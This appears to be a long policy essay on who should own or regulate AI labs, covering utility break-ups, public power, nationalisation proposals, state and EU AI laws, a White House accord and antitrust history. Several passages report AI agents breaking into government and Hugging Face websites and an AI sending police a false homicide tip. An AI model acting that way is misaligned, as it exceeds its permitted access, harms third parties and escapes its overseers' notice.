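In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) examines which parts of AI a government might nationalise. He finds the safety argument for nationalisation strongest for frontier models, where catastrophic misuse is most plausible, and weak for data centres and applications. Utility rules, by contrast, work best for standard computing time and worst for new models. Treating cloud companies as utilities could therefore help smaller developers a great deal without making the most capable models much safer.

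Regulation also gives a company a strong reason to influence politicians, because they help decide how much it earns. In Ohio, the electricity company FirstEnergy gave about $60 million to a group secretly controlled by the speaker of the state's House of Representatives, Larry Householder. He helped pass a 2019 law that made customers subsidise two nuclear power stations owned by a FirstEnergy subsidiary. A jury convicted him of racketeering in 2023. Price control did not prevent this spending, and AI companies have far more money than FirstEnergy.

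### Breaking up the electricity holding companies

American governments have also changed who owned electricity companies. In the 1920s, a few holding companies, which mainly existed to own shares in other companies, controlled much of the industry. By 1932, three groups controlled nearly half of it, according to the SEC Historical Society.

Many utility holding companies were pyramids. Suppose an investor owns just over half of company A, which owns just over half of B, which owns just over half of C, which owns just over half of a local electricity company. The investor controls the electricity company but has a claim on only about a sixteenth of its profits (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). Each further link in the chain roughly halves that claim. Pyramids gave investors a larger share of the votes than of the profits, as shares with ten votes each do for founders today.

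Pyramids also undermined price regulation. A holding company could sell management or construction services to its own electricity company at an inflated price, which the electricity company would report as an operating cost and pass on to customers. State commissions often had no power over parent companies in other states. If a government regulated a cloud company's prices today, the company could do the same by buying chips from a sister company at an inflated price.

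#### The 1935 Act

During the Great Depression, the biggest utility holding companies went bankrupt, and the best-known owner, Samuel Insull, fled to Europe to escape fraud charges (Phenomenal World, 2026). He was later acquitted. The industry founded a trade association in 1933 to improve its reputation and influence the laws it expected, but Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in 1935. According to Karst's *Public Utility Holding Company Act 49 Stat. 803 (1935)*, the Act's purpose was to disperse the ownership and control of gas and electricity companies.

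The Act let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator, limit each large holding company to one connected system in one region, plus closely related businesses. According to Brent (2023), in *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 (PUHCA)*, the Act also banned more than two levels of ownership above a subsidiary. It presumed that anyone with 10% of a utility's votes controlled the utility, unless they could show otherwise.

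The SEC feared that the Supreme Court would strike the Act down. According to the SEC Historical Society, the agency waited for at least one hostile justice to retire and first defended only the duty to register, which the Court upheld in 1938. The Court did not test the power to break up companies until 1946.

#### *North American Co. v. SEC*

North American was a holding company with about 80 subsidiaries in 17 states and the District of Columbia. They supplied electricity to more than three million customers and also ran railways, a coal mine and amusement parks. The SEC ordered North American to keep one system and give up the rest.

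The US Supreme Court upheld the order. North American argued that it was only a large investor and left the electricity companies to their own managers. The court replied that control could come from "subtle or unexercised power", since many of those managers had ties to North American and had never needed instructions. It held that Congress could regulate such a company because its business crossed state lines, and that the SEC did not have to prove North American itself had abused its position. It also found that the order did not take property without compensation, because the Act required a fair plan and did not force a quick sale for cash.

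Later that year, in *American Power & Light v. SEC*, the US Supreme Court also upheld the power to simplify or dissolve pyramids.

#### What the break-up changed

The number of registered public utility holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. The Business Professor, an educational website, reports in *Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* that they had given up about $12 billion of assets by 1948, mostly under plans they drew up themselves once it was clear that the SEC would otherwise force them to. The restructuring was largely complete by 1952, 17 years after Congress passed the law, according to the SEC staff study *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995). At the pace of AI development, a lab could replace its models dozens of times in 17 years.

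Each local company kept its monopoly after the break-up, so households saw no new competition. But the companies were now small and simple enough for state commissions to regulate, which means the ownership remedy helped the conduct rules work. The break-up did not end utilities' political influence. Cleveland Electric Illuminating, one of the companies North American had to give up, later became part of FirstEnergy.

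In the early 1980s the SEC told Congress that the Act had achieved its purpose and recommended repeal. The 1995 study also concluded that other securities laws now protected investors, but it recommended that regulators keep the power to inspect the companies' books and their dealings with one another. Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

### Public and private electricity compared

Regulated private companies serve about three-quarters of American electricity customers. Cities, other public bodies and customer-owned cooperatives serve the rest. The largest public producer is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933 to control floods, build dams and sell power. It sells mainly to city utilities and cooperatives in parts of seven southern states.

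President Franklin Roosevelt wanted public power stations to serve as a "yardstick" for judging whether private companies charged too much. Publicly owned utilities charge households less on average, but part of the difference comes from advantages unrelated to good management. They pay no dividends and generally no federal income tax, they can often borrow more cheaply, and many have priority access to cheap electricity from federal dams.

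Studies that directly compare the costs of public and private utilities find no consistent advantage for either. Scott Atkinson and Robert Halvorsen (1986) found no significant difference in cost efficiency between public and private American utilities after accounting for the effects of regulation. John Kwoka (2005) found that public utilities had lower costs for distributing electricity to customers, while private ones had lower costs for generating it. Training frontier models is probably more like generation because it depends on large, risky investments. Running a chatbot for the public may be closer to distribution.

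*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) found that publicly owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities broke pollution and drinking-water laws more often than privately owned ones, and that regulators were less likely to punish them when they did. Disasters have happened under both kinds of owner. In 2008, a dam failed at a power station run by the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority and released more than a billion gallons of wet coal ash. In 2018, equipment belonging to PG&E, a regulated private company in California, started a wildfire that killed 85 people.

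Public ownership has given presidents influence over the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). In 2020 Donald Trump removed its chair and another director because of a plan to outsource computing jobs, and the TVA dropped the plan. In 2025 he removed more directors, which left the board without enough members to make major decisions. The first episode might encourage people who want elected leaders to control AI, but both would alarm anyone who fears what a president could do with it.

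### A public alternative

Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to offer cloud computing alongside the private companies. Researchers and small developers could use it if private prices were too high, and the competition would push both sides to improve. They also suggest a cooperative cloud that universities, nonprofits and government would own and run for research. Its owners would have less reason to overcharge because they would also be its customers.

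American officials have planned something similar, the National AI Research Resource, but Narechania and Sitaraman warn that it could end up buying computing time from the same cloud companies it should compete with. In 2023 a federal task force estimated that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years, a little over 1% of what Amazon alone expects to spend on property and equipment in 2026. That much money could support a lot of university research but not a frontier lab.

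A public service could still act as a yardstick without being the largest. A government that ran its own data centres would know what an hour of computing costs, which would help it judge private companies' prices. A public model well behind the frontier would give it much less leverage, because customers can already download good models for free.

### Nationalising labs that fail

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who worry about AI companies' political influence, argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that the leading labs may never make lasting profits. The labs' models are expensive to train and lose value within months, and competitors give away similar ones. If investors lose confidence, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over the labs instead of letting them disappear.

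The proposal would divide each lab in two. Its research and product development would become a public body similar to the national laboratories, supervised by Congress. Its computing operations would become a utility with local or regional owners and strict rules on how much it could charge and invest. The public labs would carry no advertising, train only on licensed data and stop trying to build AI that replaces people. They would also avoid some of the duplicate training runs that competing companies pay for.

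Taking over the labs after they fail would be much cheaper for the government than buying half of a healthy company, and a bankruptcy court could release the labs from many of their contracts. But the labs rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, so the government would not acquire it in the takeover. It would have to keep renting that power, buy data centres or regulate the cloud companies too.

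The argument is also in tension with itself, because if free models are only a few months behind and work almost as well, the public would lose little when a lab closed. Schneier and Nathan Sanders reply that the labs' products are plainly valuable because so many people use them, even if the labs' owners cannot make money from them. That is a good reason to keep the services running for a while, but not necessarily to pay for the next generation of models.

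Keeping staff would also be difficult. Schneier and Nathan Sanders want to bring salaries into line with civil service pay and accept that some people would leave. After a general crash, there might be few companies able to offer them more, but if only one lab failed, its best researchers could join the others.

Nothing like this has happened yet. Three months after they wrote, Anthropic completed its record listing despite operating losses, and investors still value OpenAI at hundreds of billions of dollars.

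The plan would also bring two competing labs under one government. Congress would control their budgets, but most existing national laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, whose head answers to the president. Schneier and Nathan Sanders mention that universities could house the labs instead. That would give a president less direct control, but a university would still need federal money to train frontier models.

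## The case for regulating conduct and leaving ownership private

Supporters of conduct rules want to limit what AI labs do without taking their shares or setting their prices, but they disagree about how strict the rules should be. Libertarians want little beyond existing law, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants the government to be able to block dangerous models.

### The argument for rules

A rule that labs must test their models for dangerous abilities applies whoever owns the lab, so it would still apply if the founder sold the company or a government took it over. Senator Sanders's public fund would have votes only at companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts, so it would have no vote at a well-funded new lab with no sales. A testing rule could cover that lab's first frontier model.

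Rules can also target a harm directly. In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) propose first checking what existing law covers, then addressing specific problems such as fraud, civil rights abuses and cyberattacks. A law against AI fraud protects people from small companies as well as from OpenAI, while changing OpenAI's shareholders does nothing about fraud by small companies. This approach works best for harms that victims notice and is much less useful against a model with a secret loyalty.

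A legislature can amend a rule that turns out badly, but it would struggle to return half of a company's shares after investors had traded the rest for several years. Huddleston and DeHaven compare AI in 2026 with the internet in 1996, and recall later headlines that treated Yahoo and MySpace as unbeatable. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that officials who co-owned AI systems would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserved support. This is a good objection to the Trump administration's deals with individual companies, but a weaker one to Sanders's bill, which would take the same fraction of every large AI company.

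The remaining argument is that the state should be a neutral referee. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* warns against the government being an AI company's regulator, customer and shareholder at once. A regulator with no shares has one less reason to favour a particular lab. But private ownership doesn't guarantee neutrality. Huddleston and DeHaven themselves point out that the government labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to change its product for the Pentagon. The government owned no Anthropic shares at the time.

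People who want much stricter rules also defend this approach. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that technology companies pursue profit and that regulation can change what is profitable. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wants mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it. That is a reason to influence those choices, but it doesn't settle whether to regulate those people or replace them.

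### The rules in December 2026

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January. New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and an Illinois law also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains that all three focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce the risks they find.

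The last column of the table shows how long Anthropic would take to earn enough to pay the largest fine at its third-quarter rate of $17.0 billion, or about $128,000 a minute.

| Measure | Main requirements | Who enforces it | Largest penalty | Anthropic's time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
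| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Register; publish a safety framework and model reports; report serious incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 8 minutes, then 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days |
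| US federal review before release | None; developers may submit models for review | Nobody | None | – |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside audits, both voluntary | Nobody | None | – |

#### New York and California

According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the RAISE Act covers developers of frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. All of these developers must publish reports on their frontier models and disclose serious incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must register and publish a safety framework. The law mainly targets catastrophes, such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. New York will exempt the incident reports from its public records law, so the state may learn of problems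 that voters and customers never hear about.

A new office called DIGIT will handle registration and incident reports under the law, and on 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

California's law requires large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks they have assessed from using their own models internally. This matters for concentrated power because it gives officials some information about unreleased models, though that information comes from the developers.

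#### The European Union

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", so its developer must meet the duties in the table. The European Commission can fine the developer and order it to restrict or withdraw the model. For a company as large as Anthropic, the threat of losing European customers might matter more than the fine.

Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the definition of a serious incident in the Act's reporting rules suits finished AI products better than the models inside them, and can miss incidents that cause no physical damage. The Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. This helps because the Commission is the only enforcer, but a company could still argue in court that the guidelines go beyond the Act.

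#### Federal measures

The United States has no comparable federal law. A 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days to review a frontier model before release (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*). The White House decided to show the details only to selected companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*), so outsiders cannot tell what a model has to do to pass.

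After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and interacted improperly with government websites, the White House said in October that AI companies must report security incidents and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) calls this a striking assertion of authority so soon after President Trump had approved a voluntary system.

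Members of Congress have drafted stronger rules. A bipartisan House draft from June would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, but House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A Senate draft would give AI firms a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). It would also override state laws.

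### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord with Amodei, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It asks each company to take four steps:

1. Set up "robust internal controls".
2. Guard against models getting into other computer systems unintentionally.
3. Hire an independent auditor to check whether the controls work.
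4. Create a board committee to evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) describe three of these steps in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions the protection against unintended access. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* notes that it is not legally enforceable, although the text suggests that Congress might eventually turn the steps into law.

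Critics call this self-regulation because the companies hire the auditors and their own boards receive the results. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) objects that no public authority sees the reports or can punish a company that ignores them. Trump also proposed a committee of about ten people to watch over the industry, but did not define its powers. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking, or had promised to take, some of the steps.

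In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf rejects Amodei's comparison between bank supervision and the monitoring of Anthropic by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. He argues that banks listen to supervisors who can impose serious penalties.

The accord's effect also depends on who holds the voting power in each company. Zuckerberg can elect Meta's whole board, so the members of the committee that judges Meta's controls would owe their seats to him. A committee at Anthropic, where the trust elects most of the directors, could be more independent of the managers. The same voluntary rule could restrain one company much more than another. Sending the audits to a public agency would reduce this difference.

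### Objections and replies

#### The firm knows more than the regulator

New York announced the first full-time employee of its AI office only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A small office will depend heavily on what the labs choose to report, and the labs themselves may not know everything. Görgen describes how OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, discovered this after OpenAI had failed to notice it.

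Transluce's discovery is a good argument for outside audits. An auditor with access to a lab's records could also look for problems that leave no public trace, as long as the regulator, not the lab, chose what to examine.

Employees are another source of information. Görgen cites *New York Times* reporting that, months before OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI staff warned managers that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during testing. According to the reporting, managers replied that the tests had to keep to the release schedule. California's law protects certain safety staff from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Such protection would help more with a danger that several employees could see than with a secret loyalty that only two or three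 people knew about.

#### The firms help to write the rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they plan to launch by early 2027. Görgen reports that the authority would help decide how labs report incidents. This troubles him because OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. The day before the White House accord, Amodei also gave the Senate majority leader suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks.

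Legislators need the labs' expertise, so excluding the labs would produce worse rules. New York's $500 million threshold reduces the risk that regulation entrenches the leading labs, because it spares smaller developers the most expensive duties. Industry also influences ownership remedies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute complains that AI companies are helping to design public wealth funds, and OpenAI itself suggested the size of its 5% gift.

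#### Penalties come after the harm

Suppose a lab can earn an extra $57 million, 1% of Anthropic's recent monthly revenue, by releasing a model before it has finished the required safety tests. If *G* is the gain, *F* the fine and *p* the chance that the regulator finds out, the fine removes the incentive only when

*pF* > *G*.

A $3 million fine would not be enough to deter violations even if the regulator caught every one. A fine of 3% of annual revenue, about $2 billion at Anthropic's current rate, would be enough if the regulator caught one violation in 30. Bad publicity and lawsuits also deter violations, but the American fines are too small to work alone.

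No fine can undo a deadly epidemic. For dangers of that kind, supporters of regulation want tests before release and the power to block a model, as in the Senate draft. The review could delay useful models as well as dangerous ones. It would also miss a lab that misused a model internally, unless the rules applied from training onwards.

Legislation is slow as well. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than the law can adapt. This weakens the claim that rules are easy to revise. Congress could let an expert agency update the technical details, but a director backed by enough votes could still act sooner.

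#### Rules about products don't limit political spending

A lab can pass every safety test and still spend its profits on elections. Limiting that spending falls to campaign-finance law, but American courts allow few limits. Since *Citizens United* (2010), the government has been unable to cap companies' independent election spending, and lower courts have applied the same reasoning to donations to super PACs. Congress could still require more political groups to name their donors. Federal contractors are already barred from donating to super PACs that support or oppose federal candidates. That ban covers AI companies that contract directly with the government but not their executives' personal money, so Brockman could keep funding the super PAC network Leading the Future.

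VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund and that Musk has promised every American child a share of SpaceX. These voluntary gifts would spread some of the wealth, but Anthropic and Musk would still choose the recipients. R Street prefers broad taxes to public ownership, and taxes would at least leave the choice of who benefits to elected politicians.

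This is the hardest objection for supporters of conduct rules to answer. It also applies to a voting trust, which would leave a founder's fortune untouched. It is only a partial argument for a 50% public stake, since half of a $700 billion fortune would still pay for many campaigns.

### The slowdown dispute

In September 2026 the labs' leaders said they wanted to slow down, which was an unusual test of whether rules could restrain them. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

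#### Why an agreement could be illegal

If one lab delays a model, its customers can go to a rival, unless all the labs have agreed to delay. Antitrust law therefore treats an agreement between competitors to restrict output much like an agreement to raise prices.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes several ways labs could cooperate. They could test each other's models, warn each other about incidents, share computing power for safety work, or agree to pause if a model crossed a danger threshold. The pause carries the most legal risk because it directly restricts what the labs develop. Joint testing leaves each lab free to release its model, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025.

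Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of antitrust law may discourage useful cooperation. The federal government's general guidelines on cooperation between competitors might have reassured the labs, but officials withdrew them in 2024.

#### The request for a waiver

Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption, which would permit a coordinated slowdown. The two requests deserve different answers, since a conversation about test results restricts competition far less than a joint decision to hold back new models.

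The request met resistance. The administration used the phrase "moat-digging", implying that the labs wanted to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies were sincere in seeking both more regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption. But other senators had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow one to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

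#### The collusion lawsuit

On 18 September four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development, mostly through their leaders' public statements on 12 September, and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers across the country. They don't object to a lab slowing down by itself, or to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

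The subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Four executives who praise the same idea in public may each be giving their own opinion, and Altman's reply supported common federal safety requirements without promising to delay any particular model. The subscribers' loss is also hard to measure while models keep improving. But the case could discourage cooperation even if it fails, because companies that lose a private antitrust case must pay three times the damage they caused.

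#### Talks without an exemption

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question in November opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes several who suggest a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. One expert warns that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harmed competition.

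Another expert cites *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned competitive bidding by its members, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Labs that defended an agreed slowdown by saying competition makes AI unsafe would face the same difficulty.

Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Supervision could make such talks safer for competition. For example, a government lawyer could limit them to test results and security, and stop any discussion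 of prices or release dates. But neither a supervisor nor a business review letter can prevent customers from suing, so such talks are better suited to exchanging information than to agreeing on a pause.

A law that set the same limit for every lab would avoid the antitrust problem, because each lab would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its rivals. Antitrust law generally allows the labs to lobby for such a law together. Changing the owners would not avoid the problem, because trustees at two labs who agreed to delay their models would be restricting competition just as founders would. Sanders's bill also forbids its public fund to coordinate competitors. But a common limit needs a government willing to impose it, and Trump rejected the labs' calls for regulation in September.

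## What antitrust history shows about break-ups and conduct decrees

The antitrust law that discourages AI labs from agreeing to slow down also lets American courts reorganise companies. For more than a century, judges have had to choose between breaking up companies that violated the law and ordering them to change their conduct. Some of these orders followed a trial, while others were consent decrees, which are court-approved settlements that bind a firm to stated changes in its structure or conduct.

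| Case | Suit filed | Remedy | Years from suit to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 1906 | Division into 34 companies, 1911 | 4½ |
| Alcoa | 1937 | Owners of both Alcoa and a Canadian producer had to sell one holding, 1950 | 13 |
| Du Pont and General Motors | 1949 | Du Pont had to give up its General Motors shares, 1961 | 12 |
| AT&T, first case | 1949 | Free patent licences and a limit on its other businesses, 1956 | 7 |
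| AT&T, second case | 1974 | Separation of the local telephone companies, 1984 | 9 |
| Microsoft | 1998 | Conduct rules, 2002 | 4½ |
| Google search | 2020 | Conduct rules, 2025 | 5 |
| Google advertising | 2023 | Conduct rules, 2026 | 3½ |
| Meta | 2020 | None, because Meta won in 2025 | – |

### Dividing a company without dividing its owners

#### Standard Oil

In 1882 the owners of about 40 oil companies, led by John D. Rockefeller, transferred their shares to nine trustees, who ran the companies as one business. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered the Ohio company to leave the trust. The trustees dissolved the trust, but the same people still owned the companies. In 1899 the owners moved their shares into a company in New Jersey, where the law had begun to let one corporation own others.

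In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order to dissolve Standard Oil of New Jersey. The company complied by distributing its shares in 33 subsidiaries to its own shareholders, in proportion to their holdings. John D. Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of the parent, now owned a similar fraction of each former subsidiary. The subsidiaries' share prices rose sharply, and his fortune peaked at about $900 million in 1913.

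A pro rata split can leave competition weak because the owners lose when one of their companies takes profit from another. Suppose one oil company could gain $100 million in profit by cutting its prices, at a cost of $150 million to its neighbour. The gain is smaller than the loss because customers keep the difference. Someone who owns a fraction *a* of the first company and *b* of the second gains

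*aG* − *bL*,

where *G* is the first company's gain and *L* is the second's loss. An owner of 25% of the first company alone would gain $25 million from the price cut. An owner of 25% of both would lose $12.5 million and would prefer that the two left each other alone.

In 1917 the FTC found that the companies split from Standard Oil still kept largely to their own sales territories, and it blamed their common shareholders. It recommended a law against common ownership of companies that a court had separated. The successors later began competing in each other's territories as shares changed hands and demand for petrol grew. But newer companies such as Gulf and Texaco had been taking business from Standard since before the ruling. Standard's share of American refining had already fallen from about 90% to under two-thirds by then, so it is hard to credit the break-up with much of the competition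 that followed.

Rockefeller's family also kept some of its power. In 1929 his son led a successful campaign to remove the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana, although the family and its allies owned only about 15% of the shares. If a court split Meta in two and gave each shareholder the same stake in both companies as they had in the original, Mark Zuckerberg would keep a majority of the votes in each.

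#### Alcoa

Alcoa produced about 90% of new American aluminium before the Second World War. In 1928 it transferred most of its foreign operations to a Canadian company, Aluminium Limited, and distributed that company's shares to Alcoa's shareholders. A few families, including the Mellons, therefore had large holdings in both companies. A federal appeals court ruled in 1945 that Alcoa was an illegal monopoly, but left the remedy to be decided later.

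Meanwhile, the government sold most of the aluminium plants it had built during the war to two newcomers, Reynolds and Kaiser. By 1950 Alcoa had about 51% of American capacity, Reynolds 31% and Kaiser 18%, so the HHI had fallen from at least 8,100 to about 3,900. The trial judge, John Knox, decided not to break up Alcoa, but he ordered major shareholders of both Alcoa and Aluminium Limited to sell their shares in one of them.

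Knox's order gave two existing companies different owners, which the Standard Oil dissolution had not done. It is the closest precedent for making a founder choose between the two halves of a divided AI lab. But the order did not weaken those families' influence over whichever company they kept. Most of the new competition inside the United States came from the sale of the wartime plants. The government cannot easily repeat that sale in AI, because private companies own nearly all the large data centres.

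#### Du Pont and General Motors

The chemical company du Pont bought about 23% of General Motors (GM) between 1917 and 1919. By the late 1940s it supplied about two-thirds of the paint and other finishes that GM used. In 1957 the US Supreme Court ruled that the shareholding was illegal because it gave du Pont an advantage over other suppliers. The court held that the government could challenge the purchase whenever it threatened competition, even though du Pont had bought the shares nearly 40 years earlier.

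The trial judge let du Pont keep its 63 million GM shares, but he passed most of the votes to du Pont's own shareholders and barred the two companies from sharing directors. The Supreme Court rejected this remedy in 1961 and ordered du Pont to give up the shares.

The judge's plan was flawed because it gave GM votes to du Pont's shareholders, who would profit if GM overpaid du Pont for paint. They owned all of du Pont's paint business but, through du Pont, only 23% of GM. If GM paid $1 million too much, they would gain $1 million from the sale and lose $230,000 on the GM shares, leaving them $770,000 better off.

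Independent trustees would not have had that motive, but du Pont would still have profited from GM's success and might have favored it over other car makers. The decision is therefore a warning against using a voting trust to restore competition, though it matters less if the aim is only to stop a founder from misusing AI.

The decision also matters for Amazon's and Google's largely voteless stakes in Anthropic, since both companies sell Anthropic computing power, much as du Pont sold paint to GM. Their stakes are smaller than du Pont's was, and the government would have to show that the stakes are likely to reduce competition. But it could not lose merely because the shares are voteless or were bought years ago.

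### AT&T tried both remedies

#### The 1956 patent licences

By the mid-twentieth century, AT&T's Bell System provided most American telephone service. It bought nearly all its equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, and did its research at Bell Labs. The Justice Department sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The 1956 consent decree let AT&T keep Western Electric. In return, AT&T had to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of most businesses other than regulated communications.

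In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) measured other inventors' use of the 7,820 Bell patents by counting how often later patents cited them. They compared this with citations to other patents of the same age and technology that inventors had cited about as often before the case. A 2017 version of the study estimates that citations to the Bell patents rose by about 17% in the first five years, with much of the increase coming from young and small companies.

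The increase came entirely from outside telecommunications. Within the industry, a company that used Bell's patents to build a better telephone exchange still had few customers for it, because Bell's local companies kept buying from Western Electric. Watzinger and his colleagues conclude that compulsory licensing works only if the dominant firm cannot shut its competitors out of the market.

A similar order today might require an AI lab to license its models' weights. It would probably achieve less, because American patents then lasted 17 years, whereas competitors often match a released model within months. A patent also explains how an invention works, while weights reveal little about how to train the next model. To have a lasting effect, the order would have to cover future models or training methods, which would reduce the lab's reward for developing them.

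#### The 1984 break-up

The government sued again in 1974, alleging that AT&T used its control of local networks to obstruct competitors in equipment and long-distance calls. The two sides settled in 1982, and on 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its 22 local telephone companies, which became seven regional groups. It kept Western Electric, Bell Labs and its long-distance business, but no longer controlled the local networks that its rivals needed to reach customers.

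AT&T also distributed the regional companies' shares pro rata. This did less harm than it had at Standard Oil, because AT&T had about three million shareholders and no shareholder with a stake as large as Rockefeller's. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to about half in the mid-1990s.

Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patenting in telecommunications with patenting in other fields before and after the break-up. They estimate that American inventors' telecommunications patents rose by about 19%, with companies outside the Bell System accounting for the increase. Companies may file more patents without having better ideas, and telecommunications was changing rapidly in the 1980s anyway. Still, separating the businesses apparently led to more telecommunications inventions, which free access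 to Bell's patents after 1956 had not done while Bell controlled the main customers.

In *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (2001), the economist Robert Crandall studied the major monopoly cases and found little evidence that break-ups had lowered prices or increased output. He regards the AT&T break-up as the main exception, but thinks a rule requiring local companies to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms could have achieved the same result. Canada's experience supports his view, because the country opened long-distance calls to competition in 1992 without breaking up its telephone companies.

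American regulators tried to make AT&T connect its rivals before its 1984 break-up. In the 1970s, the long-distance company MCI spent years fighting AT&T in court and before the Federal Communications Commission over the connections it needed. The equal-access rule worked better after the break-up, when the local companies no longer belonged to a long-distance carrier and had little to gain by breaking the rule.

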